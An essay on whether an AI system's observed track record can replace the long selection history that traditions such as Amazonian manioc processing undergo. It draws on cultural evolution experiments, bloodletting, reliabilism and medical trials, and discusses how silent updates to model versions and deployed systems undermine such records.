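# Can an AI system's track record replace the testing that traditions receive over generations?

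## The question and the terms it needs

Many traditional practices work even though the people who follow them cannot say why. According to researchers who study cultural evolution, this is because over generations people copied those who did well, so the practices that served them spread and others died out. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now also give answers whose reasons their users cannot follow. Users usually base their trust on a record of good results in use, which may cover a few years or only a few weeks. Whether such a record can replace generations of testing depends on questions in the theory of knowledge and statistics, and on how companies update the systems they sell.

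### Two people who follow advice

A cook in the Colombian Amazon prepares bitter manioc, a root that releases cyanide if eaten unprocessed, by the slow method her grandmother taught her. She knows no chemistry. She has probably never seen the illness it prevents, because the method works. The evolutionary biologist Joseph Henrich makes this observation in a book chapter that the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints in part. If asked why she uses the method, the cook can point to her family and neighbours, who eat manioc and stay well, and to the method's age. Societies in the Americas have lived on bitter varieties for thousands of years with no evidence of chronic cyanide poisoning.

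An official in a ministry has to decide which of several hundred organisations will receive a grant. An AI system reads the applications and recommends a list, which he adopts. This example is invented, but the situation is common enough. Leam's *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (2026) reports that civil servants increasingly use AI to read and analyse policy documents. In Britain, the Home Office uses two such tools in every asylum decision, one to summarise the case and one to search policy and country information, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026). In the United States, officials used ChatGPT to help choose which humanities grants to cancel, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026). A federal judge blocked the cancellations as unconstitutional and criticised that use of AI.

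The official can point to last year's recommendations, which his colleagues were mostly content with, to the supplier's test scores, and to the other offices that use the same product, but not to reasons he has checked. The system will print reasons if he asks for them, but *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) argues that explanations don't help a user who has no grounds to trust them.

### Terms for the evidence

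Both people act on an *opaque answer*, one whose correctness its users cannot check by following the reasons for it. Whether an answer is opaque depends on who is asking. A toxicologist could check the manioc method step by step, and a grants specialist with a free month could work through the applications. Opacity also occurs outside machines. Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) notes that people have long dealt with processes, including other people's minds, whose start and end they could see but whose middle they could not.

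The cook's method has a *selection history*, the process by which people tried, copied, kept or dropped variants of a practice over generations according to how they turned out. None of these people needs to understand the practice. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) gives the example of a hunter who sees that his uncle's bow shoots farther than his own. The uncle's bow is thicker, tapers less and has a different plait in its sinew. The nephew copies all three features, although only the plait makes the bow shoot farther. As long as bows with that plait are reliably more powerful, people who copy successful archers will spread it, along with the useless features.

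The *track record* of the official's system consists of the observed outcomes of its past answers, good and bad, under stated conditions. A list of successes is not a track record, because it leaves out the failures. Neither is a test score, because test conditions may differ a good deal from those in the ministry. Using an answer adds nothing to the record until someone has seen how it turned out. Open Rights Group found that Home Office experts checked 0.3% of the asylum summaries that the tool generated between April and July. If no other check or complaint brought errors to light, the remaining 99.7% are evidence of little except heavy use. Ordinary users also rarely check. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites a figure of under 1% for the share of people who click through from Google's AI summaries to see whether the summary matches its source.

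How fast a record can grow depends on the *outcome delay*, the time between acting on an answer and being able to see whether it was good. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), which draws on practitioners' accounts of their own systems, one participant found AI most valuable in real-time recovery work, where feedback arrives within seconds, and least valuable in monthly planning, where feedback takes weeks. For a badly processed root, the delay is years or decades. For a grant, it may be the life of the project, and if the official turns down an organisation that would have done well, he may never find out.

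### What the official is asking

The system on the official's desk contains a language model, a program that continues text. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) outline how it works in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*. The model turns the text it receives into lists of numbers, passes these through many layers of arithmetic, and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. If the pick involves chance, the same question can get different answers. The arithmetic depends on a very large set of stored numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training the model on a great deal of text.

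An engineer with access to the weights could write out every step of this calculation and still not understand why the model gave its answer. Queloz and Beckmann point out that the mathematical description has the same form whether the model's diagnosis is accurate or ludicrous. A track record is appealing partly because it seems to let people tell good answers from bad ones without interpreting the arithmetic.

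A track record has to be a record of something, and with AI systems there are several candidates. The narrowest is a *snapshot*, one fixed set of model weights identified by a date or code. OpenAI tells developers on the page for its GPT-6 Astra model that snapshots let them "lock in a specific version" so that performance and behaviour stay consistent.

An *alias* is a model name that the provider can point at different snapshots over time. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company moved the alias chat-latest to new snapshots in June, August and October 2026. Google offers "latest" aliases for its Gemini models and switches them with every new release, after two weeks' notice by email. Users cannot always tell from a name whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot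 of that version, while claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same format, is a fixed snapshot.

The official consults something wider than either, a *deployed system*. This is the snapshot together with everything around it that shapes answers, such as instructions, filters, routing, search tools and reasoning settings. These can change while the weights stay the same. Anthropic warns its customers that updates to the request router, the safety classifiers (programs that screen questions and answers) or the sampling logic (the rule for picking each token) occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour under an unchanged model name. Some changes are meant only to affect speed. In February 2026 OpenAI made two models run about 40% faster and stated that the weights had not changed. Other changes affect the answers. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed an image-encoding fault that had degraded how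 two of its models understood pictures, kept the model names, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. OpenAI published both changes with dates, which providers do not always do.

### The substitution argument

The official would like to reason as the cook does. An argument that would allow it, here called the substitution argument, has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A tradition earns trust through its outcomes, and not through anyone's understanding of it.
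2. An AI system in wide use also produces outcomes, and far more of them.
3. These outcomes are the same kind of evidence as the outcomes behind a tradition.
4. They belong to the system that people are now asking.
5. So a good enough track record can stand in for generations of testing.

Fieldwork supports the first premise. Boyd and colleagues describe food taboos in Fiji that keep pregnant and nursing women away from toxic fish. Women in the same communities share the taboos but explain them quite differently. The taboos still reduce poisoning, so the protection cannot depend on the women explaining them correctly. This does not make survival over generations good evidence for every old practice, a limit covered in "What selection over generations can and cannot show". A philosopher may also doubt that outcomes alone ever justify trust in something nobody understands, which is the subject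 of "Whether good outcomes can justify trust without understanding".

The second premise depends on outcomes that someone observed. A popular AI system can answer more questions in a day than a village cooks meals in a generation, but the Home Office figures show that the number of observed outcomes can be far smaller than the number of answers. The section "How much a run of good outcomes proves" calculates how high the failure rate could still be after a given number of outcomes with no failures.

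The third premise concerns the kind of evidence a track record contains rather than the amount. A million answers given last month contain a lot of information about errors that surface within a day and almost none about harms that take ten years to appear. It can also be hard to tell which past cases are similar to a new one. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a doctor who consults an AI model about a puzzling patient and wants to know how the model did in similar cases. Which cases are similar depends on what disease the patient has, which is what she is asking the model. A household that cooks the same root from the same fields every week seldom faces this problem. "What a short record leaves out" covers the harms and cases that a brief period of use will miss.

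The fourth premise is easy to overlook because it is nearly always true in ordinary life, where a person who praises a knife means the knife in the drawer. The cook can see whether she is doing what her grandmother did, but the official sees only a product name. The provider may have moved an alias or altered the surrounding system. If nobody publicly tied that change to a named version and date, it was a silent update, and the official cannot know that last year's results came from something else. "Which system a record belongs to" covers what counts as the system with the record, "How much AI behaviour has changed between and within versions" reports the measurements, and "How much of an old record an updated system inherits" covers what survives a change. "What must stay fixed for trust to accumulate" covers arrangements under which the third and fourth premises would both hold. The argument's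 conclusion is in "What the evidence supports".

### Three claims about a record

Someone who says that a system has a good record may be making any of three claims, which differ greatly in strength.

The weakest claim is that the record is some evidence. A run of good outcomes is evidence of reliability if a reliable system would be more likely to produce it than an unreliable one. Few people dispute that records can meet this condition. *Experts* (Goldman 2001), a standard paper on how laypeople can choose between rival specialists, counts past track records among five kinds of evidence that a novice can gather without becoming an expert. But evidence can raise the official's confidence and still fall far short of what he needs to make a decision.

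A stronger claim is that the record is enough for a given decision, which depends on the stakes as well as the record. Suppose that acting on a good recommendation gains an amount B compared with doing nothing, that acting on a bad one loses an amount C, and that the recommendation is bad with probability p. On average, acting is then better than doing nothing if (1 − p)B is greater than pC, that is, if p is less than B/(B + C). If the loss is nine times the gain, the official needs a failure rate below 10%. If it is 999 times the gain, he needs a rate below one in a thousand. The same record may therefore be enough for deciding which applications to read first but far too little for refusing someone asylum. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* reports a case in which practitioners judged the outcomes sufficient. For decades, airlines have scheduled their crews with optimisation software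 whose workings they cannot see. The supplier relied on feedback from use, and some 10,000 crew members look at the results and wonder why they did not get a better roster.

Even where a record is enough, the official must still decide how to use the answer. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, discusses what philosophers call the track-record argument. According to this argument, a person should let a reliably better judge's verdict replace his own reasons, because mixing in his own weaker judgement would only make him less accurate. Lange rejects this for AI systems and holds that users should treat their output as one weighty reason alongside their own. Both positions assume that the record has already shown that the system is the better judge.

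The substitution argument needs the strongest claim, which is that the record equals a selection history. A track record describes how one system's answers turned out. A selection history also includes the rival variants that people tried and gave up, and the years in which slow harms had time to appear. To equal it, a record would have to support the same conclusions about the same harms. The official can consistently deny that it does and still think the record is enough for choosing grants. He could also accept the equivalence and remain unsure what to do, because a selection history has its own limits. One objection, described on the University of Notre Dame page, is that cultural evolution favours practices that help people survive and reproduce, which need not be the most truthful or the most moral ones.

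## What selection over generations can and cannot show

A tradition can earn trust through its outcomes only if those outcomes influenced which traditions people kept. Cultural evolution researchers have worked out how this can happen without anyone understanding the practice, and they have reproduced parts of the process in laboratories. Scholars disagree about how far this process explains real traditions, including the standard example, the processing of bitter manioc.

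### How a practice improves without understanding

If a hundred families all prepare the same poisonous root, their methods will differ slightly, because people forget steps, run short of time or try something new. Children copy the method they see at home or in a household they admire. Families whose method keeps them healthier raise more children and attract more imitators, so better methods are slightly more common in the next generation. That generation makes its own mistakes and experiments, and the process repeats. The methods can improve this way even if nobody notices that some families are healthier because of how they cook.

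*Maintenance of prior behaviour can enhance cultural selection* describes this as a Darwinian process and gives stone tools, violin sound holes and aeroplane landing gear as historical examples. The process can build up methods that are *causally opaque*, Henrich's term for a practice whose users cannot easily work out what each step does or how the steps depend on one another.

Close copying protects such methods. In experiments that the University of Notre Dame page describes, a demonstrator opens a puzzle box using some steps that have no visible connection to the reward. Children and adults copy those steps even when they are alone, and even after being told to leave the pointless ones out. Such copying is sensible when a seemingly pointless step in a recipe removes a poison, although it looks foolish with a puzzle box.

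Methods with small advantages spread slowly. Suppose one family in a hundred has a better cooking method, and people copy such families 10% more often than others. The ratio of better to worse methods starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. It reaches 1 to 1 when 1.1ⁿ = 99, which takes about 48 generations, or roughly 1,200 years. If people copied the better families twice as often as others, seven generations would be enough. This simplified calculation leaves out chance, which in a small village can wipe out a good method while it is still rare. But it illustrates how selection over many generations can spread a method whose advantage is far too small for any one cook to notice.

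The calculation also assumes that people copy better methods more often. Clarke and Heyes (2017), in *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, a review of Henrich's book, ask why they would, since Henrich holds that people often cannot recognise a good design. They suggest a possible answer, which is that people tend to imitate those who are older, more successful or more prestigious. If those people happen to use better tools, the better tools will spread by accident. This works only where such people do use better tools, and Henrich gives examples where they do not. This explanation is most plausible for practices that strongly affect who is healthy and prosperous, such as the preparation of a staple food.

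*Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning* (Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman, 2025) reports an experiment on selection over generations that used an online fishing game. Its 1,093 participants formed 12 separate groups, each with six successive generations of about 15 people. Each player chose a bait in 12 rounds, saw which fish it caught, and left written advice for the next generation. The researchers passed on a player's advice with a probability that depended on how well that player had chosen. Players had no reliable information about which fish was worth more, and did not know that anyone was selecting the advice. Choices still improved over the generations in the groups where each bait kept catching the same fish.

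Selection therefore works when nobody can see who is succeeding. However, the researchers had guaranteed that success led to copying, which is the step Clarke and Heyes want explained. They had also given the first generation good advice, which named either the best bait or the best fish, so the game was more a test of whether selection keeps useful knowledge than of whether it finds any.

### The wheel experiments

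In 2019, Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published the best-known experiment on improvement without understanding. They used a wheel that rolled one metre down a sloping track. It had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which gives 20,736 possible arrangements. The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia and the position of its centre of mass. Weights close to the axle lower the moment of inertia, which makes the wheel easier to spin. A weight far out on the top spoke raises the centre of mass, which gives the wheel a better start, but it also makes the wheel harder to spin. The fastest arrangement balances the two effects.

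French university students took part in 14 chains of five people. Each student had five trials, saw the wheel's speed after each one, and passed the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next person. Afterwards, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. The average speed on the last trial rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, against a maximum of about 154. Understanding did not improve, as the average prediction score was 4.60 out of 10 in the first generation and 4.47 in the fifth. Guessing among the three permitted answers would give about 3.3.

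In another 14 chains, students could also write a short theory for their successors. Wheel speed rose no faster in these chains, and understanding again barely changed. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both properties, and 18 received an irrelevant one. Students who inherited a theory about one property tried a narrower range of wheels. They scored better on questions about that property and worse on questions about the other. The narrower search did not slow their wheels, but Derex and colleagues expect it to do more damage where many properties matter.

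Two other teams dispute the finding about understanding. Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon noticed that one of the three permitted answers, "no difference", was always wrong. A student who expected each answer to be right about equally often would have lost about a third of the marks. For *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, the Lyon team rebuilt the wheel and wrote longer tests without that option. In their version, understanding rose along with speed.

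Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran a third version of the experiment in Gothenburg, with 90 people in 18 chains, and reported it in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. The wheels again got faster over the generations. Scores on the pairs test were unrelated to wheel speed, but people who wrote better theories tended to build faster wheels, and the theories improved over the first four generations. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the pairs test is flawed because it tests people on comparing wheels after they have practised building them.

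All three teams found that wheels got faster down the chain. The Lyon and Gothenburg results are good evidence that people learned something about the wheel along the way. But the case for trusting traditions depends only on the more modest finding that a practice can come close to its best form while most of its users understand it only partly. A bigger limitation is that students saw each wheel's speed within moments, so these experiments cannot show whether selection also finds methods, such as those for processing manioc, whose benefits take decades to appear.

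Evidence from working craftsmen fits the modest finding. Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes interviews with 64 skilled bow-makers among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania. The interviewers asked, for example, whether a stronger pull or a larger gap between string and bow would make the arrow faster. The bow-makers understood some of these relations but not others, and older men knew no more than younger ones. Some of their design choices seemed to follow custom more than performance. Even so, the Hadza get most of their meat by hunting with these bows.

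### The case of bitter manioc

Henrich relies most on the example of manioc, also called cassava. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid into a drink, but leave the fibre and starch to stand for two more days before baking them. The work takes about a quarter of their day.

In the chapter that the University of Notre Dame reprints, Henrich imagines a mother who tries to save some of this time. She reasons that the procedure is meant to remove the bitter taste, and finds that boiling alone removes or reduces it with far less work. Boiling also prevents the immediate symptoms, such as vomiting and diarrhoea. Her family eats well for years before developing goitre, nerve damage or paralysis of the legs, and by then nothing links their illness to the change of recipe. Henrich concludes that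 she would have done better to trust the method she inherited.

The chemistry supports his claim about boiling. According to *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides*, boiling, baking or frying fresh roots, whole or in pieces, usually leaves half or more of the cyanide in the food. This is probably because heat disables the root's own enzymes, which would otherwise break down the compounds that release the poison. Grating the roots before cooking helps because it brings the enzymes into contact with these compounds while the enzymes still work.

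Henrich also points to Africa, where manioc arrived about four centuries ago and still poisons people. If a full method takes many generations to evolve, manioc should be more dangerous where it arrived more recently. *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* describes konzo, a sudden and permanent paralysis of the legs, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Otherwise healthy schoolchildren in areas with konzo also show cognitive impairment compared with children from other areas.

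Manioc poisoning is often fast and easy to recognise. After an outbreak in Uganda in September 2017, investigators traced the illness to cassava flour from a single wholesaler. Symptoms typically begin four to six hours after the meal, according to *Outbreak of Cyanide Poisoning Caused by Consumption of Cassava Flour*. People who fall ill that soon can suspect the food and experiment with ways to make it safer, with no need for blind selection. But they lose this feedback once the food no longer causes immediate symptoms. The impaired schoolchildren in Congo had no paralysis to alert their parents, which suggests that harm continues at doses people do not notice.

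Fieldwork in Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) strengthens the objection. In *Shortcuts in cassava processing and risk of dietary cyanide exposure in Zaire*, Banea, Poulter and Rosling compared villages in Bandundu, a region where konzo occurred, with villages in neighbouring Bas-Zaire, which had none. They interviewed 70 women individually in 1989, held group discussions, and followed some women through their daily work.

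In Bandundu, women used to soak the roots for four or five nights. In 1975 a new highway to the capital brought traders with lorries, who asked for roots soaked for only two or three nights because well-soaked ones broke up on the road. Women who needed cash quickly cut the soaking further, sometimes to one night. They meant these roots for sale, but in the dry season most families often ate them too. The women knew that such food could make them ill within hours, and shortcuts became a taboo subject. In Bas-Zaire all the women still soaked their roots for at least four nights, which they treated as an absolute minimum.

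The people of Bandundu had a safe method, knew some of the danger of departing from it, and did so because they were poor. This makes Africa weaker evidence that safe processing takes more centuries to develop than the continent has had. But it supports Henrich's practical advice. Banea and colleagues suggest that health workers in places like Bandundu may need to say little more than "Stick to grandmother's methods".

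The same researchers also found evidence of causal opacity. They asked two local women to process roots using three common shortcuts, then measured the poison left in the flour. The level considered safe is 10 milligrams of cyanide equivalents per kilogram.

| Shortcut | Cyanide equivalents in flour (mg per kg) |
|---|---|
| Small pieces, soaked one night | 26 |
| Large pieces, soaked one night | 115 |
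| Small pieces, soaked two nights | 185 |

For the small pieces, a second night of soaking made the flour about seven times as poisonous. The extra soaking softened the roots, so the pounded pieces dried quickly in the sun and the enzymes stopped working before they had broken down the toxic compounds. Four nights are safer than one or two, but a cook who reasoned that every extra night makes the flour safer would have been wrong about the second.

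Processing may explain only part of the difference between the Amazon and Africa. *Plant cyanogenic glycosides* attributes konzo to cyanide combined with a diet low in sulphur-containing amino acids, and notes that it is common in droughts and food shortages. *Chronic poisoning by hydrogen cyanide in cassava and its prevention* (2002) adds that protein deficiency makes the body less able to clear cyanide. A processing method that keeps a well-fed population healthy could therefore fail to protect a hungry one from konzo. Amazonian peoples may also have evolved some physical tolerance, though that is speculation.

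The Tukanoans also have some knowledge of the manioc they handle. In *Why "Bitter" Cassava?*, Wilson and Dufour (2002) note that the Tukanoans grow mainly high-cyanide varieties although low-cyanide ones are available, and assume that higher yields are part of the reason. Growers who maintain both kinds presumably know that one needs more care. On balance, manioc processing is a good example of a method whose full value its users cannot see, but it is much weaker evidence that selection built the method without people observing, experimenting and drawing conclusions.

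### What a long history supplies as evidence

The history of the manioc method contains kinds of evidence that a list of good results may lack. This is true however much of the method people worked out deliberately, so the official in the ministry does not need to settle that question.

Selection over generations includes competing variants. Neighbouring regions often process manioc differently, and Banea and colleagues connected the length of soaking with the disease konzo by comparing Bandundu and Bas-Zaire. If every village had soaked its roots for one night, people might have taken konzo for a normal part of life. Without a comparison, people also can't tell whether a practice caused a good result or the result would have happened anyway.

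A tradition has also usually gone through varied conditions, such as droughts, poor harvests and changes of diet, so it has faced a harder test than a practice that people have used only in good years. Practices may even adapt to local conditions. Henrich recounts a study of 4,578 traditional recipes from around the world, in which the biologists Jennifer Billing and Paul Sherman found that people in hotter climates use more spices, and more of those that kill bacteria best. They suggest that families who ate safer food were healthier and attracted more imitators. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because hot countries may simply grow more spice plants.

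Testing over generations also gives slow harms time to appear. People who eat manioc from childhood to old age do so for long enough that chronic poisoning could develop, and so do their children. Selection can act on such harms even if nobody identifies the cause, provided that affected families have fewer children or fewer imitators. Modern products can also have delayed harms (see "What a short record leaves out").

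Finally, the people who follow a practice bear its results. A cook who prepares manioc badly poisons her own household, and her neighbours have less reason to imitate her. The highway in Bandundu partly broke this connection. Traders asked for shorter soaking and gained from it, while village families developed konzo. City customers reported no toxic effects, possibly because some of the poison disappeared during storage and transport, so their experience did not reveal the harm in the villages.

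### Where long survival misleads

Selection spreads whatever people copy, whether or not it is good for them. Clarke and Heyes point out that the products that accumulate could be pleasant but harmful, or could be copied readily while making no difference to their users. A language may gain speakers because its neighbours like how it sounds, or because its speakers invade, kill the neighbours and take their land. The language survives in both cases, but its survival does not prove that it is better for the people who speak it.

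Even a useful practice may have far more followers than it has had tests. *Cultural evolution with uncertain provision of learning resources* cites the anthropologist Alan Rogers, who showed that copying can become a stable part of a society without making the group any better off. Suppose that conditions change from time to time, and that a practice which fits present conditions brings a benefit b. Some people find such a practice by trial and error, but the effort reduces their gain by c, leaving them with b − c. Others copy and avoid that effort, but they gain b only if what they copy still fits.

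While copiers are rare, they mostly copy people who have tested the practice recently, so they do better than b − c and their numbers grow. As they multiply, more of them copy other copiers, and more of what they copy is out of date. Their advantage shrinks until they average b − c, the same as people who learn alone. Copying is now common, but the average person is no better off than if everyone had learned alone. In later models, the whole group did benefit once people had more sophisticated ways of learning. So a million people who copy a practice without checking it add very little evidence to what the few who tested it found out.

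Habit weakens the test further. According to *Maintenance of prior behaviour can enhance cultural selection*, people in experiments most often repeat what they did before, instead of copying someone else or trying something new. So a practice can last simply because nobody reconsiders it.

Failures are also hard to count. A group whose practices ruined it may have died out, scattered or joined its neighbours, often leaving no one to describe what it did, so anthropologists mostly study groups that lasted. Even if a fair number of the groups that trusted their ancestors' methods failed, the survivors' traditions would all look old and proven. "How much a run of good outcomes proves" covers the statistical part of what can be inferred from a long run without disaster.

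A treatment can survive for generations even if it rarely helps, as bloodletting did. European doctors used it widely for more than two thousand years to treat fevers, pneumonia and many other illnesses, with the support of the most respected physicians, including Galen in the second century. Drawing blood does help in a few conditions, such as an excess of iron in the body, but for most of these patients it was useless or harmful.

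An invented example shows how such a practice can last. Suppose that of 100 patients with a fever, 80 would recover with no treatment and 75 recover after bleeding. A doctor who bleeds all of them sees three recoveries for every death. He credits the recoveries to the treatment and blames the deaths on the fever. Because he leaves nobody untreated, he can't see that five more patients would have lived without it. He also bears none of the harm, and his pupils copy him because he is eminent. In the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre Louis studied a few dozen pneumonia patients, comparing those bled early with those bled later. He found much less benefit than his colleagues believed in, which centuries of use had not revealed.

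A practice's long history also doesn't support the reasons people give for it. Naskapi hunters in Labrador used to heat a caribou's shoulder blade over coals and read the cracks as a map of where to hunt. Henrich suggests that this worked, if it did, because the cracks were more or less random. When hunters keep returning to places where they had success, the caribou learn to avoid those places. If his explanation is right, selection favoured the ritual even though the hunters' belief that bones can locate caribou was false.

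Selection over generations can fail completely when the environment changes. In half of the groups in the fishing game by Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, the fish that each bait caught changed with every generation. Players in these groups passed on more advice about which fish to aim for, and this advice remained true. But most also mentioned baits, often to explain how to catch the right fish, and this information was frequently out of date. Their choices did not measurably improve over the six generations.

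*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that someone who copies a technique without understanding the reasons for it can succeed while the situation stays the same, but needs those reasons to adapt it when materials or tasks change. Sometimes luck protects people who lack that understanding. In Bas-Zaire the daily staple is a steamed manioc loaf that requires soft, well-soaked roots, so a cook there could not shorten the soaking without spoiling the loaf. In Bandundu, however, people eat a porridge made from flour, which can be cooked even from badly soaked roots.

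### A checklist for comparing records

We can distinguish manioc processing from bloodletting by the properties of their histories, but not by age alone. We can examine an AI system's track record for the same properties.

| Property | Question | Manioc processing | Bloodletting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing variants | Did people compare it with alternatives, including doing nothing? | Yes, neighbouring groups used different methods | Rarely, since doctors seldom left similar patients untreated |
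| Varied conditions | Did people use it in bad times and unusual cases as well as ordinary ones? | Yes, over thousands of years in the Amazon | Yes, but they learned little without comparisons |
| Time for slow harms | Did people follow its users for longer than the slowest serious harm takes to appear? | Yes, households ate the food all their lives | Yes, but they blamed harms on the illness |
| Results borne by followers | Did those who chose the practice live with its results? | Yes, cooks fed their own families | No, doctors chose and patients bore the results |
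| Visible failures | Would failures have come to light and stayed on record? | Partly, since chronic poisoning is hard to trace and failed groups leave few records | Poorly, since a death after bleeding looked like a death from disease |
| Selection by outcome | Did better results for users make people more likely to keep or copy it? | Plausibly, through healthier families | Weakly, since pupils followed eminent teachers |
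| Continuity of the practice | Is it still the practice that built up the history? | Yes where people keep all the steps, no in Bandundu after 1975 | Broadly yes |
| Continuity of conditions | Do the conditions that affect its results still hold? | Not where diets worsen or trade rewards shortcuts | Broadly yes, which did not make it beneficial |

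## Whether good outcomes can justify trust without understanding

The long history of manioc processing gives an observer some reasons to trust it, but the cook may know little of that history and none of the chemistry. According to reliabilism, an influential theory of justification, she can still be justified in believing that her food is safe, even if she can't give any reasons. If that is right, the official in the ministry might be justified in the same way.

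### Reliability without reasons

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified when it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. A woman with good eyesight is justified in believing that a cup is on the table, even if she knows nothing about optics. Alvin Goldman set out this view in a 1979 paper, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* describes as a turning point in the theory of knowledge. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, still counts reliabilism among the leading theories of justification, though it has well-known problems.

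Goldman illustrates the value of reliability with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, provided you still use the same machine. If an unreliable machine makes a good cup by luck, that cup gives you no reason to expect another.

On the simplest version of the theory, the official's beliefs are justified if his AI system is in fact reliable, even if he has never seen its record. An impressive record doesn't help him if the system is unreliable. The record can give him grounds for thinking that the system is reliable, and many philosophers believe that he needs such grounds. Olsson's *Reliabilism* lists the case of Mr Truetemp among the standard objections. A surgeon secretly implants a device in his head that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. He has no idea where these thoughts come from and has never compared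 them with a thermometer. Many philosophers deny that he knows the temperature, although the device is reliable.

A month of checks against a thermometer would put Truetemp in a much better position, even if he never learned about the device. But the checks have to be independent. If the official asks the system to review its own past recommendations and it endorses them all, he learns almost nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* discusses this kind of problem, in which a theory makes it too easy for people to learn that a source is reliable.

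### Computational reliabilism

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) apply reliabilism to computer simulations. They argue that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning it produces trustworthy results most of the time. They call this view *computational reliabilism*. It answers a problem raised by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who had pointed out that simulations run through more steps than any person could follow and check. If justification required checking them all, scientists could not justifiably believe the results of any large simulation.

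Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek also expect researchers to have reasons for trusting the methods they use to judge whether a simulation is reliable. A simulation that needs random starting conditions is worthless if its random-number generator is faulty, so somebody has to check the generator, and then the method used to check it. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of checks ends.

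They accept four sources of reliability:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations it is meant to solve. Validation compares its results with measurements of the world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build the model in several different ways and see whether the results agree. Two very different simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak, although they differed by 5% to 10% on how many people would catch it.
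- **A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.** This covers how the techniques behind the simulation have performed before, including where they failed.
- **Expert knowledge.** Durán and Formanek consider this weak on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Past success is therefore one of four sources, and it is mostly the success of techniques rather than of a particular product. Durán and Formanek warn that a technique with a good history in one field may be unreliable in another. They also assume that researchers stop adjusting a simulation at some point.

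The official could use most of these sources without looking inside the model. He could ask grants specialists to reread a sample of applications, run the same applications through a rival system, and find out how similar tools have performed elsewhere. Agreement between two systems would be weaker evidence if both had learned from much the same text. Verification is harder to apply here, because nobody has written down equations that define a good grant recommendation.

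In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) extends the theory to machine learning and states that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record". He uses "reliability" to mean how often a system would be right across an appropriate range of cases, including ones that have not come up yet. He counts three kinds of evidence for reliability: technical performance, the scientific knowledge built into the system, and the judgement of the relevant communities after open debate.

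Durán's main warning concerns a program said to recognise criminals by their faces. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs, and it sorted them correctly about 95% of the time. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original result was not just memorisation. Durán argues that the 95% accuracy still doesn't justify believing the program when it labels someone a criminal, because the program has no connection with what researchers know about crime.

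A defender of track records could reply that Wu and Zhang used the wrong record. They counted people as criminals if they were wanted or convicted, so the score measured agreement with the authorities. If the two groups of photographs came from different sources, the network might have learned to recognise the source. Testing it on new photographs could expose that fault without any theory of how the network works. But someone would first need to know enough about courts and photographs to see that the existing test was inadequate. Judging a system purely by its outcomes therefore still requires some understanding of the task, though not necessarily of the system.

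A system's good record may also be limited to one place. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgement. Neither this disagreement nor the American record could settle who was right. Durán explains what the official should look for, but leaves open how much of it is enough and how to weigh different kinds of evidence when they conflict.

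### The argument from medicine

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that tested accuracy can matter more than explanation, and that medicine already works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain.

London adds that plausible explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease. In one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. The researchers stopped it early because these participants developed cancer and died at higher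 rates than the control group. London concludes that where causal knowledge is incomplete, preferring an explainable system to a more accurate one can lead to avoidable deaths.

London's argument supports trust in systems that have passed rigorous tests, and most track records are not that kind of evidence. In a randomised trial, chance decides who receives the drug, so patients who received it can be compared with similar patients who did not. Doctors who used bloodletting lacked this comparison, and the official lacks it for last year's projects. London reports that roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and that half of those that reach the final stage of trials fail, although all of them had looked promising. An AI system whose only evidence is satisfied users is in a similar position to a drug that has not yet been through trials.

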